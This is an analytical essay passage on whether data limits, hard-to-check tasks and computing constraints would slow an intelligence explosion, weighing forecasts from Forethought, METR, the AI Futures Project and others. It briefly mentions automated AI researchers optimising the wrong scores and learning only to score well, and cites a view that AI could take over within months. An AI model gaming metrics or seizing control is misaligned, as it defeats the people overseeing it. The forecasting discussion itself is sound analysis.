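*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess is poor at Go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero mastered both games. The Transformer, the network design behind most language models, was developed for text and also works for images and sound. So automated researchers might invent an algorithm that learns from as few examples as a person does, which could then learn each job in the economy. Forethought thinks companies could gather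 the data for this in a few months.

Reed anticipated a version of this reply. He asks how researchers in a data centre could tell which of two learning algorithms is better without a varied set of real problems to test them on. Forethought answers that the researchers would have some real tasks, including AI research itself.

AlphaZero only partly supports Forethought's argument. Chess and Go both have perfect rules, instant resets and a clear winner, so AlphaZero shows only that an algorithm can carry over between tasks with all three. Human learning is a better example, since it evolved among hunters and also works for string theory. But evolution tested it on an enormous variety of real situations over a very long time, which is the kind of testing Reed says a data centre lacks.

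If the new algorithm learns as much from one product launch as a good founder does, a hundred copies could each launch a product and pool what they learned, giving the system more experience than any founder has had. The system would still have to wait eighteen months and pay for a hundred launches. If it counted only successes and failures, even a hundred results would be too few to tell a 20 per cent success rate from a 10 per cent one reliably, so it would also have to learn from details such as complaints and lost orders. A few months is plausible for jobs that give feedback within days, such as customer support or bookkeeping, but too optimistic for a founder's job.

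Forethought agrees that a shortage of data could delay the first phase, in which AI comes to match human researchers, because there is much less data showing good research taste than there is code. It is more confident about what happens after that phase.

### Whether a handicap stays constant

Forethought expects two data problems once AI research is automated. First, models understand today's methods partly because people have written millions of posts and programs that use them, and none would exist yet for a method newly invented by AI. Second, developers now improve training data largely by drawing on human experts. Once AI surpasses those experts, it would have to construct better examples from scratch, which takes more computing.

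Forethought argues that these problems make every step harder by about the same proportion. Progress would then be slower but would still accelerate. Suppose three successive steps would otherwise take 12, 8 and 5.3 months. If each takes 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, and each is still a third shorter than the one before.

This is correct for a handicap that multiplies every step by the same number. The table compares it with two other kinds.

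| Step | No handicap | Every step 50% longer | Six extra months per step | Handicap grows by half each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 14 | 18 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 8 | 11.3 | 18 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.6 | 18 |

If each step requires a fixed six-month wait, for instance to see how customers respond to a new model, progress accelerates at first, but no step can take less than six months. If the handicap grows by half at every step, progress stops accelerating, and if it grows faster than that, each step takes longer than the last.

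Which column is right depends on the task. Forethought's constant handicap seems fair for the lack of written material about new methods, and may even be pessimistic, because better learning algorithms would need less material. The handicap could grow for work that is hard to check, because people can judge a research plan slightly better than their own but may struggle with one that is far better. Plans that reach further into the future also take longer to test. Nobody has measured how such a handicap changes, so Forethought's conclusion is better supported for AI research with measurable results than for the choice of what to research.

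### A lag of about two years

Todd thinks that people who expect checkability to hold AI back confuse being worse at something with not improving at it. He puts AI a couple of years behind on harder-to-check tasks. He argues that checkability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on these tasks but take longer, and some skill carries over from tasks that are easier to check. He accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. He thinks four more years of current trends would probably produce AI that is superhuman at many of the difficult tasks.

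Todd also thinks it could happen much sooner, because finding a more efficient learning algorithm is probably a checkable task. It is checkable in the sense that researchers can count how many examples an algorithm needs to reach a given score on tasks it has not seen before. But this requires tasks with scores, so the count would not show how quickly the algorithm learns something like choosing products. Like Forethought's argument, Todd's generalizes from tasks with scores to tasks without them.

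A single figure of two years also covers very different cases. The lag appeared to be about three months in short AI experiments where researchers hid the score. Models choosing between research proposals have scored too close to chance for anyone to estimate a lag yet.

### Work that nobody can specify

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects people to remain a bottleneck. In his conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argues that AI's effects will resemble those of earlier powerful technologies such as electricity, unless something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern. He takes that possibility seriously, but says no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

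In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Narayanan responded that handing tasks to AI is far from the same as speeding up scientific progress. He expects AI to do any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving people the work between tasks, which is "hard to formalize but still essential".

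Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 80 are work that AI can do ten times as fast and 20 are work that only people can do. With AI, the project takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, so it is about 3.6 times as fast. If AI did its part instantly, people would be the bottleneck, but the project would take only 20 days, which is five times as fast as before. Narayanan's point therefore implies slow progress only if the human part is large, or if it grows because people have more AI work to review.

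Narayanan's evidence that it is large comes from software. Many teams now have AI write nearly all of their code. He says they release software moderately faster, but it remains unclear whether users are better off. He adds that institutions improve the wrong thing because gains in a researcher's productivity are easy to see, while scientific progress is visible only in retrospect. This is a reward-specification problem for a whole field. Unlike most forecasters, he welcomes the human bottleneck, because it gives people a chance to oversee what AI does.

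### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's research from inside. It reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The published part relies on an index that combines many benchmarks. The main result, as given in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

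Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Readers cannot check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

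METR's conclusion covers "well-specified tasks", and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. That evidence is good support for the claim that checkable skills are improving faster than before, but it doesn't show whether skills that are hard to check are too. If they are, Todd's lag shrinks, because two years of progress at the old pace takes about one year at double the pace.

METR tested some of those other skills two weeks later, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models again did better on long tasks. But METR also asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing an evaluation means deciding what is worth measuring, so this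 result is directly relevant to Reed's claim that automated researchers would improve the wrong scores. However, it covers only one point in time, so it cannot show how quickly models are getting better at designing evaluations.

### From a faster pace to a date

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's assessment to move its predictions earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which exists when a company would rather rely on its AI systems alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks.

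The forecasters estimate that AI alone has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times what it was. If the overall pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI's contribution is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. All the forecasters expect the superhuman researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

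They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Extending employees' estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. They also took their earlier model and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. Several of these methods rely on information from Anthropic, so they are not independent.

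The earlier model's forecast was also far off. Three months before, even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. They were right to update, but a model that failed this badly may have other faults.

### Two kinds of research taste

All these extrapolations leave open whether research taste is one skill or several. Ron Bodkin's *AI Takeoff* (2026) adapts the AI Futures model to separate two kinds of research taste. Researchers try ideas in small experiments, run the best one at full scale and hope that the result is useful. Bodkin uses *transfer* to mean the share of the small-scale gain that remains at full scale, which is narrower than the usual sense of improvement carrying over between tasks. *Validity* is how well the measured gain corresponds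 to real value.

Suppose a change raises a benchmark score by 10 points in a small experiment. If 60 per cent of the gain survives at full scale and half of that reflects something users care about, the real gain is 10 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 3 points. If all of the gain survived at full scale, the real gain would be 5 points. For it to be any higher, more than half of the benchmark gain would have to reflect something users care about.

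An AI system can learn to improve transfer by comparing many small runs with large ones, because each comparison produces a number. To improve validity, it has to find out whether people are better off and notice when a system has only learned to score well. In the AI Futures model, research taste improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average researcher and one who is better than five out of six colleagues. Bodkin keeps this rate for transfer but lowers it to 0.5 standard deviations for validity.

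With both rates at 3, his model predicts top-expert-dominating AI in June 2027. If validity, the hard-to-check skill, improves six times more slowly, at a rate of 0.5, this delays the predicted date by only 20 months, to February 2029.

The delay is short partly because Bodkin's rate of 0.5 standard deviations is for each year of progress, not each calendar year. Gaining 3 standard deviations of validity therefore takes six years at the 2025 pace, but two if AI research goes three times as fast. If a system learns validity only from how customers respond over eighteen months, however, faster research would not make those responses arrive sooner, and the gain might take nearer six years. Reed would presumably expect something like this. The rate of 0.5 is also an assumption, so the 20 months only illustrate how much validity could matter.

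Nathan Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, expects a similar split. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) predicts that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs. He expects experiments to become much easier and good ideas to matter more relative to good execution, but he does not think this will make the models themselves dramatically different in nature.

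### Forecasts of different events

Other forecasters disagree more widely, partly because they answered different questions. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discuss whether an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce before 2029 systems more competent than any human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Anthropic polled its own staff and the American public for *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026).

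| Who | When asked | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion, as above | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion, as above | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Institute's experts | April and May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens this century |
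| Institute's superforecasters | April and May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if it happens this century |
| Anthropic's responding staff | August 2026 | AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery | 91% expect it by 2030 |
| US adults | August 2026 | The same | 39% expect it by 2030 |

The Nobel question requires only one discovery, which could come in whichever science is easiest to check. The institute's question requires AI to do well in *every* such occupation, so the date depends on the one where AI takes longest. If AI surpassed nearly all accountants, lawyers and programmers in 2030 but took until 2045 to surpass good diplomats, the answer would be 2045. Someone could therefore agree with both Anthropic's staff and the panel. The staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do, so their disagreement is mainly about the future. Anthropic's employees know more about unreleased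 models, but they chose to work there and have a financial interest in its success.

The panel answered before METR's assessment, and its members may since have changed their minds. Their record is another reason for caution. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Eighteen months is a short test for a forecast about 2050, though, and forecasters who underestimated measurable progress may be less wrong about occupations where progress is hard to measure.

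Some people expect faster change than the table shows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training from human preferences, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Dwarkesh Patel has long argued that today's models learn poorly on the job. He still holds that view in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), but now expects superintelligence by 2030. People can therefore think that models learn poorly from experience and still expect superintelligence soon, provided they expect automated researchers to fix the problem.

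These forecasts are also hard to check, because reasonable people would still disagree after seeing one result. Erdil gives an 80 per cent probability that the event he and Kokotajlo discuss will not have happened by 2029, and Kokotajlo gives about 50 per cent at most. If it has not happened by then, the result would favour Erdil's view by not much more than 1.6 to 1. If it has, the result would favour Kokotajlo's view by at least 2.5 to 1.

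### Disagreements that better checking would not settle

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about computing and the returns to research. Erdil doubts that AI systems with a fixed supply of computing power and real data could keep improving their own efficiency fast enough to make ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo thinks this is more likely than not once AI research is automated. They could still disagree even if every experiment could be scored perfectly, because experiments would still need processors and each improvement might be harder to find than the last.

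Forethought identifies the same weak point in its own case. Some better algorithms show their full benefit only in larger training runs, so algorithmic progress might be half as fast if computing power stopped growing. That would halve r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. In a simple model where better software speeds up research in proportion, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 12 months, the next two would take 9.5 and 7.6 months with r at 1.5, but 15 and 19 months with r at 0.75. A constant data handicap cannot cause this slowdown, because it lengthens every doubling equally. Forethought calls the limit from fixed computing power a computing bottleneck and accepts that it could prevent an intelligence explosion.

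Forecasters also disagree about how quickly AI could change the physical world. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who expect very capable AI soon also expect it to change the world slowly. She proposes asking how many years of progress in fields such as batteries and robotics would fit into one calendar year once AI could do all the scientists' intellectual work. Some of the delay in these fields doesn't come from unclear goals, since engineers may need years to test a battery's life even when everyone agrees on how to measure it. Narayanan's view combines this kind of delay with delay from unclear goals, because he thinks many of the obstacles to superintelligence lie outside the laboratory.

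The dispute between Reed and Forethought does depend on hard-to-check outcomes, as does the gap between Bodkin's two dates. In both cases, the question is how fast AI systems learn to judge what is worth doing, and whether they must wait for real-world results to learn it. METR could collect evidence on this by repeating its evaluation-design test with each new model. If the designs became useful within a year, Bodkin's rate of 0.5 would look too low. If models kept improving twice as fast on well-specified tasks and METR's staff still rejected every design in 2028, the rate would look about right or too high.
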